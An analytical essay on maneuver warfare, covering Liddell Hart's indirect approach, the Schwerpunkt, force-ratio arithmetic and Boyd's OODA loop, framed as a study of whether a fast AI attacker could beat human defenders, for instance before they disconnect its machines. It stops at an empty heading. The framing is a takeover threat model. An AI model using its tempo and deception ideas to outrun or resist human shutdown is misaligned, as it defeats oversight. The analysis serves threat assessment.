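# Maneuver warfare, the indirect approach and tempo: can a fast attacker deny defenders the time to adapt?

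## What it means to attack weakness rather than strength

Maneuver warfare is a family of military doctrines that call for putting strength against an opponent's weak points and acting faster than the opponent can respond. The aim is to disable the enemy as a system, so that surviving units can no longer fight as one force. It is usually contrasted with attrition, which means wearing an enemy down through the cumulative destruction of people and equipment. Modern versions draw on the British writer B. H. Liddell Hart, who advised advancing where the enemy is least ready, on the German practice of giving one main effort (*Schwerpunkt*) priority over everything else, and on the OODA loop, a model of decision-making in combat by the US Air Force colonel John Boyd.

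The doctrine is relevant to advanced AI because an AI attacker might plan and act much faster than people. If speed against weak points can decide a war between armies, it might also let such an attacker win before human defenders had time to adapt, for example by disconnecting the machines it ran on. Whether that follows depends first on the doctrine's requirements for an attacker, which go well beyond speed.

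### Attrition and maneuver as a range

The U.S. Marine Corps' *Warfighting* (MCDP 1, 1997) is an influential statement of the doctrine. General A. M. Gray issued the first version in 1989, and several foreign militaries published translations. A 2018 reissue changed only gendered wording, and the Corps had made no other update to the 1997 text as of March 2023, according to Breaking Defense (2023).

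The Marine Corps treats attrition and maneuver as two ends of a range. At the attrition end, a commander sees the enemy as a collection of targets and attacks them systematically with superior firepower. The commander attacks enemy concentrations because they contain the most targets, and measures progress by casualties, damage and ground taken. The side with more material and more capacity to absorb losses should win, so war is as much an industrial problem as a military one.

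A commander who relies on maneuver avoids enemy concentrations and looks for weak points whose loss would stop the whole force from working. *The Conduct of War*, the last chapter of the U.S. Marine Corps manual, describes the goal as shattering the enemy's cohesion, meaning its ability to fight as a coordinated whole. An attacker facing a line of fortifications can overwhelm each position from the front, or break through on a narrow stretch and take the rest from the side or behind, where the guns do not point.

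No real war is purely attrition or purely maneuver. The Corps classes the French defence of May 1940 as attrition and the German invasion it failed to stop as maneuver, so the same campaign includes both. Maneuver still involves killing, and the fighting may annihilate whole units where the attacker concentrates. Unlike in attrition, the purpose is to remove something the enemy cannot function without.

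With attrition, results are roughly proportional to effort, and potential losses to the risks taken. With maneuver, success is often out of proportion to the effort, but the U.S. Marine Corps warns that "for exactly the same reasons" incompetent maneuver carries a greater chance of catastrophic failure. Its list of maneuver campaigns includes a failure, the 1944 Allied landing at Anzio, which was an attempt to get around the grinding battles of the Italian front. The warning is easy to overlook because the famous cases are mostly victories, but anyone who uses the doctrine to argue that a fast attacker would win has to account for this risk.

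### Strong points, weak points and the cost of attacking

Marines call an enemy's strong points surfaces and its weak points gaps. The same ground can be either, depending on who is attacking. A forest is a surface for tanks, which it slows or stops, but a gap for infantry, who can slip through it. A gap may also be a seam between two units' areas, or a period of time, such as the hours when a unit has overextended itself. Gaps seldom last, and enemies disguise how they have positioned their forces. An attacker who mistakes a surface for a gap sends its best troops against the defender's strongest forces.

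A centre of gravity is an important source of the enemy's strength. A critical vulnerability is a weakness that, if exploited, would seriously damage the enemy's ability to fight, and attacking it is often an indirect way to get at a centre of gravity. Suppose an army's centre of gravity is an armoured division that is too strong to attack head-on. The fuel trucks behind it may be a critical vulnerability, because the tanks can't keep moving without fuel.

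The Marine Corps doubts that one well-chosen blow will usually be enough, although that idea gives maneuver much of its appeal. It expects most enemies to have no single centre of gravity on which everything depends, or to protect it well, so an attacker will often have to strike several lesser targets at once or in sequence. It advises commanders who cannot tell which weaknesses are critical to exploit any they find until a decisive one appears. That takes time and gives the defender evidence of what is happening.

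The side with the initiative sets the terms of the fight and leaves the other to react. This is usually the attacker, though a defender waiting in ambush has the initiative if the attacker walks into the trap. Both sides face friction, a term the Marines take from the Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz for everything that makes simple things difficult in war, such as rain, a muddled order, or a bridge too weak for the tanks that need to cross it. Maneuver doctrine is meant to add to the enemy's friction, but it also creates plenty for the attacker, and the Corps admits that a style built on speed and local initiative is particularly disorderly.

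Commanders prepare for such uncertainty by keeping a reserve, a part of the force that they hold back at the start to influence events later. The U.S. Marine Corps' *Tactics*, a companion manual, gives the example of the battle for the Pacific island of Tarawa in 1943. After Japanese defenders had pinned two Marine regiments on the landing beaches, General Julian Smith committed his reserve regiment. One of its battalions landed at the island's western end and attacked the fortifications from the flank. The Marines had secured the island within 48 hours. Defenders can also use a reserve to block a breach or cut off the troops who came through it.

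Attackers also weaken as they advance, because they lose soldiers and use up fuel and ammunition. At the culminating point, they are too weak to continue and must defend. Clausewitz, in *Culminating Point of the Attack*, compared the attacker to a buyer who uses present military strength to buy advantages to trade in later peace talks. He thought a few attacks lead straight to peace, but most reach a stage where the remaining force is just enough to hold on and wait. Beyond that stage, the reaction is usually much more violent than the original attack. An armoured column that has outrun its fuel and left half its vehicles guarding the road behind has reached its culminating point, even if it has gained a lot of ground.

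### Speed and tempo

Maneuver doctrine emphasizes tempo, the rate at which one side makes effective moves relative to the other, more than how much ground an army covers in a day. An army with fast vehicles can still have a poor tempo. A battalion staff that needs a day to plan an action is slower than one that needs an hour, regardless of how fast their trucks are, and a repair team that returns a damaged vehicle overnight adds more to tempo than one that takes two days.

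The U.S. Marine Corps uses the Falklands war of 1982 as an example of relative speed. British troops crossed the islands slowly, over bad ground in foul weather, carrying much of their equipment on their backs. But the Argentine forces hardly moved after taking up their first positions, so the British were still faster than their enemy and kept the initiative throughout. The example favors the doctrine, because almost any attacker is fast compared with an opponent who stays put. Still, it shows that tempo depends as much on the slower side as on the faster one. An attacker can gain tempo by speeding up or by slowing the enemy down, and a defender can regain it in the same ways.

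Tempo also includes timing. If a force counterattacks too early, the enemy merely falls back, when waiting a little longer might have cut it off. General George Patton similarly distinguished speed from haste, saying that troops who attack without reconnaissance or supporting fire get into action early but finish late. No force can keep up its top pace, because people tire and supplies run down. Most armies therefore operate in bursts, and the other side can gain the advantage during the pauses.

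*Being Faster*, the chapter on speed in the U.S. Marine Corps' *Tactics*, illustrates the idea with a breakaway in hockey and a fast break in basketball. The attacking team scores before the other side has set up its defence. The defending team might be just as good over a whole match, but it can't use that ability in the few seconds that decide the point.

### Ten sectors

An attacker can outnumber a defender at one point even when their armies are the same size. In a simple example, two armies of 100 units each face one another across a front of ten sectors. The defender does not know where the attack will come, so it puts ten units in each sector. The attacker leaves five units in each of nine sectors and sends the other 55 to the tenth, where they face ten defending units.

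| | Attacker | Defender | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenth sector, before the defender reacts | 55 | 10 | 5.5 to 1 for the attacker |
| Each of the other nine, before the defender reacts | 5 | 10 | 2 to 1 for the defender |
| Tenth sector, if the defender moves five units there from each of the others | 55 | 55 | Even |
| Each of the other nine, after that move | 5 | 5 | Even |

The attacker has gained overwhelming superiority in the tenth sector without adding soldiers, but this leaves it outnumbered two to one in the other nine. If the defender reinforces the tenth sector or attacks in the others in time, the attacker loses its advantage.

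The Lanchester square law, a standard simple model of combat, gives a rough idea of how soon "in time" is. In this model, each side loses units at a rate proportional to the number of enemy units shooting at it. With *A* attackers, *D* defenders and an equal killing rate *k* on both sides, dA/dt = −kD and dD/dt = −kA, so A² − D² stays constant during a fight. In the tenth sector that quantity is 55² − 10² = 2,925. When the last defender falls, the attacker still has √2,925, or about 54 units, and has lost about one unit while destroying ten.

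If the defender attacks in the other nine sectors, it destroys all five of the attacker's units in each and keeps √(10² − 5²), or about 8.7, of its own. If both sides fight to the finish in every sector, the attacker ends with 54 units despite its breakthrough, and the defender with 78.

The attacker's chance depends on winning the tenth sector before losing the others. If each unit destroys one enemy unit every ten days, the fight in the tenth sector takes a little under two days, while the defender needs about five and a half to finish off the holding forces elsewhere. That leaves the attacker more than three days in which some 54 units are free to attack the neighbouring sectors or the headquarters and fuel depots behind them. Prompt reinforcements would remove most of this advantage. If 45 units reach the tenth sector after half a day, roughly 52 defenders face 55 attackers and the fight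 is close to even, but if they take three days, the sector will already have fallen.

Davis (1995), in *Aggregation, Disaggregation, and the 3:1 Rule in Ground Combat*, worked out a fuller version at RAND. He started from the rule of thumb that defenders in prepared positions on good ground can hold their own against three times their number, and asked how large an overall advantage an attacker needs if it masses on a few sectors and only feints on the rest. The attacker typically needed about 1.5 to 1 to break even. In mobile fighting, where the defender has no particular advantage of position, it needed only 0.8 or 0.9 to 1, so a somewhat smaller army could hold its own by concentrating. Davis also thought an attacker might accept being outnumbered two to one in the quiet sectors, as in the example above, especially if it was confident that the defender was neither mobile nor aggressive.

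These figures are for a defender who has not seen the concentration coming. In one of Davis's cases, the attacker needs a ratio of 1.8 to 1 against an unprepared defender. If the defender has guessed well enough to put 50 percent more units in the threatened sectors, the attacker needs 2.1 to 1.

The average break-even ratio rises further as the battle goes on. Davis gave the defender one period to commit its reserves and a longer one, four times as long in his illustration, to bring troops over from other sectors. If the battle is short compared with the time needed to commit reserves, the attacker keeps nearly all the benefit of concentrating. In a longer battle the ratio climbs steeply, and eventually both armies are facing each other in the same few sectors, unless the attacker can move its main effort somewhere new. Davis thought transferring troops between sectors could in practice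 take ten times as long as committing reserves. His reasons included terrain and supply, but also confused intelligence, disagreements between commanders and coalition politics, which make it slower to find out what is happening and agree what to do.

An attacker can lengthen that delay on purpose. By Davis's account, American generals in the 1991 Gulf War knew that Iraqi forces had not detected their concentration, and American air power would have made it hard for the Iraqis to shift troops even if they had. The US-led forces were also far better trained and equipped, so the case is poor evidence for what concentration can do between equals. A defender can prolong the battle if it is able to break off, regroup and fight again elsewhere, which gives the rest of its army time to arrive.

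Many Marines would distrust this arithmetic. The Corps holds that any doctrine that reduces war to ratios of forces and weapons is flawed because it neglects human will. The objection is fair, since the model leaves out fear, confusion and collapse. But these effects could be added to it as delays, because a headquarters in shock takes longer to understand an attack and respond, which gives the attacker extra days. The Corps has a similar idea of surprise, in which the enemy may know about the attack but learns of it too late to react effectively.

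Breaking through one sector is also not enough to win. Davis noted that a breakthrough on too narrow a front may leave most of the defending army unhurt and most of its territory unconquered. The attacker therefore needs enough time and strength to turn a local success into the failure of the whole defence before reaching its culminating point. Whether it has enough time depends partly on the defender's response time, which is how long the defender takes to notice the attack, understand it, decide, obtain authority and act.

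## The indirect approach and the main effort

In the ten-sector example, the attacker does well only if the defender has spread its units evenly and reacts late. B. H. Liddell Hart's theory of the indirect approach is largely advice on how to get a defender into that state before the fighting starts. He had personal reasons to look for an alternative to frontal attack. *Liddell Hart's Big Idea* (Danchev, 1999) reports that he served three short spells on the Western Front, the last on the Somme in 1916, and that the army later rated him half disabled by gas poisoning. He announced the theory in 1927, published it as a book in 1929 and kept revising the book until 1967.

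Much of the theory goes back to Sun Tzu, who told generals around 400 BC to avoid an enemy where he is strong and to conceal where they meant to fight. Meilinger, in *Basil H. Liddell Hart*, quotes his reasoning that an enemy who does not know the place "must prepare in a great many places" and will have few troops at any one of them. The ten-sector arithmetic shows the same effect. The 1910 English translation that Liddell Hart used contrasts "direct" and "indirect" methods, but Danchev points out that later translators prefer pairs such as "orthodox" and "unorthodox". The newer words are closer to what Liddell Hart meant, because he did not consider a march around the enemy's flank indirect if the enemy was waiting for it.

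### Dislocation

Liddell Hart compared war to wrestling. A wrestler who tries to throw an opponent who has a firm footing mostly tires himself out, so he has to unbalance him first. The equivalent in war is dislocation, which means putting an enemy in a position where it cannot use its strength effectively.

A move can physically dislocate an army by forcing it to turn suddenly and face a new direction, splitting it, endangering its supplies, or threatening its line of retreat. A move into the enemy's rear often does several of these at once. Psychological dislocation occurs when the enemy commander realizes what the move has done and feels trapped. The effect is strongest when the realization is sudden and the commander can see no way to respond. A frontal push tends to have the opposite effect, because it drives the defenders back toward their own reserves and supplies, which strengthen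 their line as it takes losses.

Ideally, dislocation defeats the enemy with little fighting. At Ulm in 1805, Napoleon marched around an Austrian army, got between it and Vienna, and took its surrender without a major battle. Liddell Hart knew that such victories were rare. He advised delaying the attack until the enemy was so badly placed that any battle would be one-sided.

An attacker who gets behind the enemy must also decide how far back to strike. The historian Jay Luvaas recounts Liddell Hart's study of cavalry raids in the American Civil War in Parameters (1990), the journal of the US Army War College. Liddell Hart concluded that cutting a supply line close to the enemy's army takes effect sooner, while cutting it near the army's base does more harm. An army that loses its main depot can still fight until its forward stocks run out, so the more damaging strike gives the defender some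 time to recover.

### An enemy who expects the unexpected

In Liddell Hart's theory, an attacker should follow the line of least resistance physically and the line of least expectation psychologically. The two depend on each other, because if a route looks easy to both armies, the defender will guard it and it will stop being easy. For this reason he favored routes with natural obstacles, such as mountains, deserts and swamps. An attacker can calculate how long it takes to cross a mountain pass, but not how long a determined garrison will hold out. Napoleon crossed the Alps in 1800 according to plan, but the small fort at Bard then nearly wrecked his campaign.

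An indirect approach can also become direct if the enemy sees the march around its flank and has time to turn, because the attacker then has to attack a new line head-on. Liddell Hart therefore wanted a distraction first, to draw the enemy's forces apart and occupy its commander's attention. He thought the distracting force might have to be larger than the one that made the main attack, and he criticized theorists who told generals to concentrate everything in one place.

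The obvious objection is that the enemy is thinking too and may anticipate an indirect approach. Liddell Hart (1930), in *The Essence Of War*, answered that the enemy will usually do the obvious thing and assume the attacker will too. That may have been a fair description of most past generals, but it is a weak answer if the defender knows the doctrine.

Suppose an attacker can come by a road or through a swamp, and the defender can guard only one of them. The attacker has a 90 percent chance of success on an unguarded road, 60 percent through an unguarded swamp, and 10 percent on either route if it is guarded. If the defender always guards the road, the attacker should take the swamp and will win 60 percent of the time. But a defender who has learned the attacker's habits will guard the swamp, and the attacker's chance falls to 10 percent. Against an equally clever opponent, the attacker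 does best by choosing at random, with a 62 percent chance of taking the swamp, and succeeds about 41 percent of the time. The attacker still takes the harder route more often, as Liddell Hart would have wanted, but can no longer count on surprise.

Liddell Hart recommended advancing along a line that threatens several objectives at once. Even a defender who knows the attacker's plans then can't tell which objective to protect, because the attacker has not yet chosen one. When the Union general William Sherman marched from Atlanta toward the sea in November 1864, his columns threatened both Macon and Augusta. The Confederates tried to protect both, and he passed between them to reach the outskirts of Savannah on 10 December. The march makes the method look easier than it is, since the main Confederate army in the region had moved toward Tennessee and left few troops in Sherman's way.

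The method also depends on timing. Suppose a defender has 20 units to protect two cities against an attacker with 15, and the attacker's road forks two days' march from either city. Covering both cities leaves the defender ten units at each. If the defender needs four days to move troops from one city to the other, the attacker will face ten units wherever it goes. If the defender can move them by rail in a day, it can wait for the attacker to choose and then meet it with all 20, so threatening two cities gains the attacker nothing.

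### The main effort

The indirect approach assumes that the attacking commander knows where the enemy is weak. Often nobody knows until the troops run into the defences. The German practice of giving priority to one main effort (*Schwerpunkt*) is partly a way of attacking without that knowledge.

The attacker first probes along a wide front with small units. Most of them meet resistance and stop, but a few find gaps and keep going. The commander makes one of these successful units the main effort and diverts artillery, reserves and supplies to it. The leading troops go around strong points and leave them for the units behind. Those units also attack outward on both sides of the breach, because a narrow breach is easy to close and leaves everyone inside it within range of the defenders' guns.

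Shifting support is probably the hardest step. The units in most trouble are likely to ask most urgently for help, and a commander who sends it to them strengthens the attack where the enemy is strongest. The commander also has to hear about the gap and act before the defender closes it, so a slow headquarters can waste its own troops' success.

Liddell Hart called his version of this the expanding torrent, after the way water runs through a crack in a bank and tears away the sides as more water follows. U.S. Army doctrine later borrowed the phrase. In a passage Luvaas quotes in Parameters, the Army wants an attack to "shift its strength quickly to widen penetrations and to reinforce its successes".

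The German offensive of March 1918 is the standard early example. Earlier in the First World War, attackers had usually shelled a sector for days and then advanced in lines toward preset objectives. Defenders could tell from the shelling where to send their reserves, and a few surviving machine guns could stop a line. On 21 March 1918, the Germans attacked the British on a front of about 50 miles after a bombardment of only five hours. The bombardment hit headquarters, telephone exchanges and artillery batteries as well as the trenches.

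Small assault groups then went forward in thick fog with light machine guns, grenades and flamethrowers. They had orders to go around any strong point that held out and push on toward the British guns, while the troops behind them surrounded it. With the telephone lines cut, British commanders struggled to find out which positions had fallen. The Germans advanced up to 40 miles in about two weeks, whereas the Allied offensive on the Somme in 1916 had gained about six miles in four and a half months.

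The German high command applied the method less consistently than the infantry did. General Erich Ludendorff had planned for his northern armies to strike the decisive blow, but the fastest progress came in the south. He sent some reserves there, but on 28 March he also launched a new attack on strong defences near Arras, which failed within a day. By then the southern troops, advancing on foot, were outrunning their guns and supplies, while Allied reserves were arriving by train. The offensive ended on 5 April short of the railway junction at Amiens. Infiltration had enabled the attackers to break in, but they could not move through the breach as fast as the defenders could bring up troops to close it. The German army used similar methods with tanks and aircraft in France in 1940.

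*Schwerpunkt* is also the word that Clausewitz's English translators render as "centre of gravity", which has caused much confusion. Clausewitz used it for something the enemy has, usually its main army but sometimes a capital or an alliance, and he wanted the heaviest blow to fall there. The main effort is assigned by the attacking commander to one of the attacker's own units, and it can move from one regiment to another within a day. The commander may well direct it at a weak division of no importance in itself, because the road behind that division leads to something important.

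### Fitting the attack to one enemy

Petersen (2012), a critic of maneuver theory, notes in *Clearing the Air* that the American strategist Edward Luttwak used the term "relational maneuver" for disabling an enemy as a system. The maneuver is relational because the attacker designs the plan around a particular enemy's weakness, so the same plan might do nothing to a different enemy.

In the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05, for example, Russia supplied its armies in Manchuria along a single railway across Siberia. Liddell Hart thought the Japanese might have done better to send part of their force against the line, instead of repeatedly attacking the Russian army. But an army that lives by foraging has no such line to cut. T. E. Lawrence, who fought alongside the Arabs in their revolt against the Turks in 1916–18, described an even more awkward opponent. In a passage that Danchev quotes, he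 observed that the Arabs had no organized forces, so a Turkish general who had learned that he should destroy the enemy's army would have no army to attack.

A relational attack therefore depends on how well the attacker knows the enemy. By Liddell Hart's account, the Persians who landed at Marathon in 490 BC hoped to draw the Athenian army away from Athens while their sympathizers in the city seized power. The army did march out, but feeling among the sympathizers had changed and they did not revolt. The Athenians beat the force that the Persians had left to cover their move by sea toward Athens, then hurried home in time to protect the city, and the Persians gave up.

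An attacker who relies on attrition can make up for some mistakes about the enemy with more shells and soldiers, but one who has staked everything on a particular weakness has less to fall back on if that weakness does not exist. Even correct knowledge can go out of date. A defender who depends on a single railway, for example, can remove that weakness without winning a battle by building a second line or storing a month's supplies at the front.

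### The campaign survey and the charge of circularity

Liddell Hart's main evidence for the indirect approach was a survey of twelve ancient wars and eighteen modern ones up to 1914, covering more than 280 campaigns. He found only six in which a decisive result followed a plan to advance directly on the enemy's main army. They were Alexander's victories at Issus and Gaugamela, Napoleon's at Friedland and Wagram, and the Prussian and German victories at Sadowa in 1866 and Sedan in 1870. He listed some 26 campaigns that he considered both clearly indirect and decisive, and mentioned many borderline cases. He thought that generals had normally chosen the direct approach, which would mean that the rarer method had produced about four times as many decisive results.

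He judged whether a campaign was indirect by its effect, the dislocation of the enemy's mind and forces, and he allowed that a general might achieve this by accident. But an army that loses decisively has nearly always suffered some dislocation by the end, so almost any great victory could meet this test.

Liddell Hart's treatment of the six exceptions shows how broadly he could apply the term "indirect". He argued that Alexander had already shaken the Persian empire by indirect means. In 1866 the Prussians planned a direct advance, but they spread their armies over more than 250 miles to use all the available railways, and one army ended up on the Austrian flank. Liddell Hart counted this as unintended indirectness. He also separately listed Gaugamela, Sadowa (as Königgrätz) and Sedan among battles in which the victor had put the enemy at a psychological disadvantage beforehand.

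The military historian Spenser Wilkinson, a contemporary, told Liddell Hart that his history was "doctrinaire" and that he was teaching dead generals how much better they would have done with his theory. Danchev agrees that Liddell Hart started from his hypothesis and went looking for confirmation. Meilinger adds that he chose his cases selectively and moved between levels of war as it suited him. The indirect approach could mean a whole theatre of war, as with Wellington's campaigns in Spain and Portugal, or a flanking move on one battlefield, as with Frederick the Great at Leuthen. Petersen argues more broadly that maneuver theory gathers all sensible practice under one name and so becomes "immune to criticism".

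A hypothetical example shows how much this could distort the results. Suppose that 220 of the 280 campaigns were really direct and 60 indirect, and that both methods worked equally often, with about 25 decisive results from the first group and seven from the second. A historian who found something indirect in 19 of the 25 direct victories, and did not search the failures as carefully, would report six direct successes and 26 indirect ones, the same figures as Liddell Hart. His survey therefore can't show whether the indirect approach worked better or he was just more likely to call a campaign indirect if it succeeded.

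The best reply is to apply the label before the result is known. An approach is indirect if, when the attacker commits, the defender does not expect an attack there and has not placed forces to meet it. By that definition, some indirect approaches have failed, including the Persian plan at Marathon, which is in Liddell Hart's own survey, and the Gallipoli landings of 1915, which he admired as a strategic idea.

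Comparisons within one campaign are also more convincing than the overall count. Ulysses Grant repeatedly failed to take Vicksburg, on the Mississippi, by direct approaches. In 1863 he crossed the river below the city, attacked from behind, and captured it. The general and the target were the same, although he also had gunboats and transports that had run past the city's guns. On the way to Atlanta the next year, Sherman advanced about 130 miles, mostly by working around the enemy's flanks. His one large frontal assault, at Kennesaw Mountain, failed. However, Sherman had the larger army, and Grant's direct approach in Virginia, though bloody, helped him by keeping Robert E. Lee's army busy.

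The case for attacking weakness also doesn't depend on the survey. The RAND calculations showed that an attacker can succeed with a smaller advantage in numbers if the defender has not guessed where the attack will come. Liddell Hart wrote in 1930 that the unexpected "cannot guarantee success" and offers only the best chance of it. This claim is defensible and much weaker than the one suggested by six direct victories in 280 campaigns.

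## Boyd's case for acting faster than the opponent can adapt

Surprise usually wears off once a defender has seen where the attack is coming. John Boyd's theory describes how an attacker might keep the advantage by changing the situation again before the defender has finished responding to the last change. Boyd was a fighter pilot who retired from the US Air Force in 1975 and spent much of his retirement lecturing on conflict. He never formally published his work, and his ideas survive mainly in his slides and in recordings of his talks. His biographer Grant Hammond edited the slides as *A Discourse on Winning and Losing* (2018), and Ian Brown transcribed the recordings for Brown and Osinga's *Snowmobiles and Grand Ideals* (2025).

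### From dogfights to a general theory

Boyd's best-known example was the air war in Korea, where American F-86 Sabres fought Soviet-built MiG-15s. He had flown 29 missions there in the last months of the war in 1953. The MiG could climb and accelerate better and fly higher, yet the US Air Force reported that Sabres had shot down ten MiGs for every Sabre lost. Boyd did not think better training fully explained this ratio. He pointed to the Sabre's bubble canopy, which gave the pilot a wider view, and its hydraulic controls, which he compared to power steering. A Sabre pilot could notice changes and switch maneuvers sooner, so the MiG pilot would be reacting to what the Sabre had done a moment before.

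Historians have since lowered the ratio. Robinson, in *The Korean War and the OODA Loop*, collects estimates of 8.2 to 1, 5.8 to 1 and as little as 1.1 to 1. The National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *MiG Alley* gives about 8 to 1 and credits better-trained pilots. Air & Space Magazine's *The F-86 Sabre, Hero of the Early Jet Age* reports that the curator Michael Hankins considers 5 or 6 to 1 reasonable. The estimates differ partly because of the wartime records, in which the Air Force accepted some kills on weak evidence and did not count a Sabre as a combat loss if it got home but never flew again.

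By one estimate that Robinson cites, the Sabres' kill ratio was only 1.4 to 1 against two elite Soviet divisions, but about 9 to 1 against all other MiG pilots. Both groups faced Sabres with the same canopy, although later Sabres also had more responsive controls, so much of the difference probably came from the pilots. Circumstances also affected the results, since Sabres caught many MiGs taking off or landing, and Soviet pilots had orders not to chase damaged Sabres out to sea.

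Boyd's idea could be defended by arguing that better-trained pilots understand a fight faster. That may well be true, but it explains the Sabre's success by training rather than by the canopy and the controls. Boyd's argument also risks being circular, as Liddell Hart's was. In a 1989 lecture to Marines, Boyd said that the Sabre was in a sense the better plane "if you examine them through the OODA loop", although the Sabre's success was supposed to be evidence for the loop.

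Boyd gave the loop another origin. When a critic at the US Army's staff college questioned the Korean evidence in the early 1980s, Boyd replied that the idea came from flight tests of the YF-16 and YF-17, two prototypes that had competed for an Air Force contract. Those tests drew his attention to "fast transients", his term for quick changes from one maneuver to another. Boyd wanted a fighter that could both lose and gain energy more quickly than its opponent. A pilot under attack could then slow down and turn so sharply that the attacker flew past.

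Boyd then generalized to all conflict. He argued in his slides that the way to win is to "operate at a faster tempo or rhythm than our adversaries". He looked for the same pattern in military history, starting with German tank commanders of the Second World War and working back to Sun Tzu. The result was "Patterns of Conflict", a briefing that grew from 90 minutes to more than four hours. A comparison of two prototypes is weak evidence about armies, so the general theory depends much more on this history and on the reasoning behind it.

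### Observe, orient, decide, act

In the simple version of the OODA loop, each side repeats four steps. Suppose a commander hears that enemy tanks have crossed a bridge (observe). The commander works out whether this is a raid or the main attack (orient), chooses to send the reserve (decide), and the reserve moves (act). The enemy then does something else, and the commander has to start again.

Boyd considered orientation the most important step because it shapes the other three. People interpret what they see through their culture, inherited traits, past experience and new information, which they keep taking apart and recombining. A commander who has been fooled by a feint before may mistake the tanks at the bridge for another one, look for the main attack elsewhere, and miss reports that more tanks are crossing.

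Boyd's final diagram of the loop, from the 1990s, has many more arrows than the simple circle. Results flow back from decisions and actions to observation. Two arrows, which Boyd labelled "implicit guidance and control", run from orientation directly to observation and action. An experienced pilot who sees an enemy turn can therefore respond without making a separate decision. The diagram also labels a decision as a hypothesis and an action as a test, so each move tests whether one's picture of the situation is right. Air University Press' *Errata* prints the full diagram, part of which was cut off in the 2018 book.

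Boyd's essay "Destruction and Creation" (1976) argues that people form such pictures by breaking existing ideas into parts and combining some of the parts into something new. His favorite illustration was the snowmobile, which someone could invent by combining pieces of earlier machines. According to *Boyd's Really Real OODA Loop* (2012), a Slightly East of New blog post on the final diagram, the essay describes how to build concepts, and the diagram's implicit arrows show how to use them quickly.

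This explains why an attacker would want to create a situation the defender has never seen. Trained defenders can act almost at once when their existing ideas fit the situation, but if nothing fits, they have to work out a new idea during the battle, which takes far longer. Boyd also drew on Gödel's incompleteness theorem, Heisenberg's uncertainty principle and the second law of thermodynamics to argue that an organization that looks only inward will become confused. Those results are about formal mathematics, particles and heat, so they are analogies at best, but his practical advice to keep checking one's ideas against the outside world doesn't depend on them.

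### Four moves behind

Boyd wanted an attacker to "compress own time and stretch-out adversary time". An attacker can compress its own time by deciding and moving faster. It can stretch the opponent's by cutting communications, using deception, or attacking in several places at once so that the opponent has more to make sense of. If this works, the opponent's picture of events stops matching what is happening, and the opponent overreacts to some threats and underreacts to others.

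Suppose an attacker changes the situation every 6 hours, and the defender needs 24 hours to act on what it observes. If the defender observes the situation at noon on Monday, its response takes effect at noon on Tuesday. By then the attacker has moved four times, at 6 p.m., midnight, 6 a.m. and noon, so the response is based on a situation four moves old. In general, the defender is about *D*/*T* moves behind, where *D* is its response time and *T* is the time between the attacker's moves.

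The harm to the defender depends on how much each of the attacker's moves changes what the defender should do. If each move has a 30 percent chance of making the planned response useless, the chance that the response is still useful after *n* moves is 0.7 to the power *n*.

| Defender's response time | Attacker's moves in that time | Chance the response still fits |
|---|---|---|
| 48 hours | 8 | 6% |
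| 24 hours | 4 | 24% |
| 12 hours | 2 | 49% |
| 6 hours | 1 | 70% |
| Under 6 hours | 0 | 100% |

In this model, the defender's chance of doing something useful depends only on the ratio of the attacker's time between moves to the defender's response time. Halving the response time from 24 hours to 12 doubles that chance. The attacker can cancel the gain by moving every 3 hours, if it is able to, or by disrupting the defender's headquarters until the response time is back to 24 hours.

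The usual account of the loop makes the stronger claim that the slower side falls further behind with each action, until nothing it does has any effect. Polk (1999) quotes a summary of this kind in *A Critique of The Boyd Theory*. That doesn't follow from a difference in speed alone. In the example, the defender is four moves behind on Tuesday and still four behind on Friday.

The defender would fall further behind if it dealt with every move in order. If it handled one move a day while the attacker made 20 in five days, it would end the fifth day 15 moves behind. It could avoid this by discarding old reports and starting again from the latest one. It would also fall further behind if its response time kept growing, for example because officers no longer trusted reports and asked for each one to be confirmed.

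Boyd probably had something like this growing confusion in mind. He listed its effects as uncertainty, doubt, mistrust, confusion, disorder, fear, panic and chaos. Price (2023), in *Colonel John Boyd's Thoughts on Disruption*, argues that the order is deliberate and that each condition leads to the next and is harder to recover from. Boyd's slides don't describe such a spiral, however, and Price's case is mostly an interpretation of them. A headquarters could plausibly collapse this way, but being slower than the attacker doesn't necessarily make a defender collapse.

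Outdated information also does much less harm if one prepared response suits every case. Suppose an attacker keeps changing which of five bridges it will use to cross a river. A defender who must guess the right bridge needs up-to-date reports. But if the defender has already placed explosives on all five, with orders to blow them up as soon as anyone confirms an attack, the attacker's choice doesn't matter. The plan also saves the time the defender would have spent interpreting reports and deciding, though the defender must still blow up the bridges before the attacker gets across.

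Under such a plan, the defender loses bridges it might need for a counterattack, and a false alarm would destroy them needlessly. Small Wars Journal's *OODA Loops in Cyberspace* notes that a stock of ready-made responses helps people move efficiently from observation to action but makes them predictable. An attacker who knew about the explosives could bring boats, or stage a small raid to make the defender destroy its own bridges.

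### Variety, rapidity, harmony and initiative

Boyd's slides list four qualities, and speed is only one of them. Variety means having many possible actions, so that the opponent can't spot a pattern. Rapidity means acting quickly but also controlling the pace, including knowing when to slow down. Harmony means that the separate parts of a force fit together and suit the circumstances, and initiative means that people act without waiting to be told. People often reduce Boyd's theory to the advice to go faster, which Hammond complains about in the foreword to Brown and Osinga.

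The 30 percent figure in the example shows why variety matters. Suppose an armoured column advances 10 kilometres along the same road every 6 hours. A defender who needs 24 hours to respond is still four moves behind, but can prepare to meet the column 40 kilometres further on. The attacker's speed causes trouble only if the defender can't predict where the attacker will go.

Boyd's example was Napoleon, who as a young general used varied and deceptive movements to beat parts of larger armies one at a time. As emperor he still moved his armies deceptively before a battle, but during it he relied more and more on massed artillery and dense columns of infantry sent against strong positions. The enemy could predict these attacks, and French casualties rose.

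Boyd thought that variety and rapidity would throw a side into chaos if it lacked harmony and initiative, but that harmony and initiative alone would make it uniform and easy to predict. A slow contestant can also succeed if it has the other three qualities. Price gives the example of insurgents who operate at a slower tempo than the army they are fighting, choose when to fight, and outlast it.

In his slides, Boyd tells readers to be faster than the enemy, so they had some reason to see him as a theorist of speed. In his lectures, he gives more weight to the ties that hold an opponent together. In 1989 he told his audience to look for "those bonds, those connections" and attack them, whether they were supply routes, radio links or trust between officers. Brown thinks Boyd's ideas about what makes people fight, cooperate or give up may be more useful today than his better-known opinions on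 German tactics.

Boyd also worked out how a defender might beat a fast armoured attack. He thought its main weakness was that it would struggle to stay both fast and coordinated as it kept shifting its strength. He therefore wanted the defender to put out a screen of outposts for early warning, slow the attacker with repeated ambushes, and hold back a mobile armoured reserve to strike its flank while the attacker was still moving. His list of armoured offensives includes twelve successes and five failures. All five were German, although he admired German methods more than anyone else's.

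### Decentralization and speed

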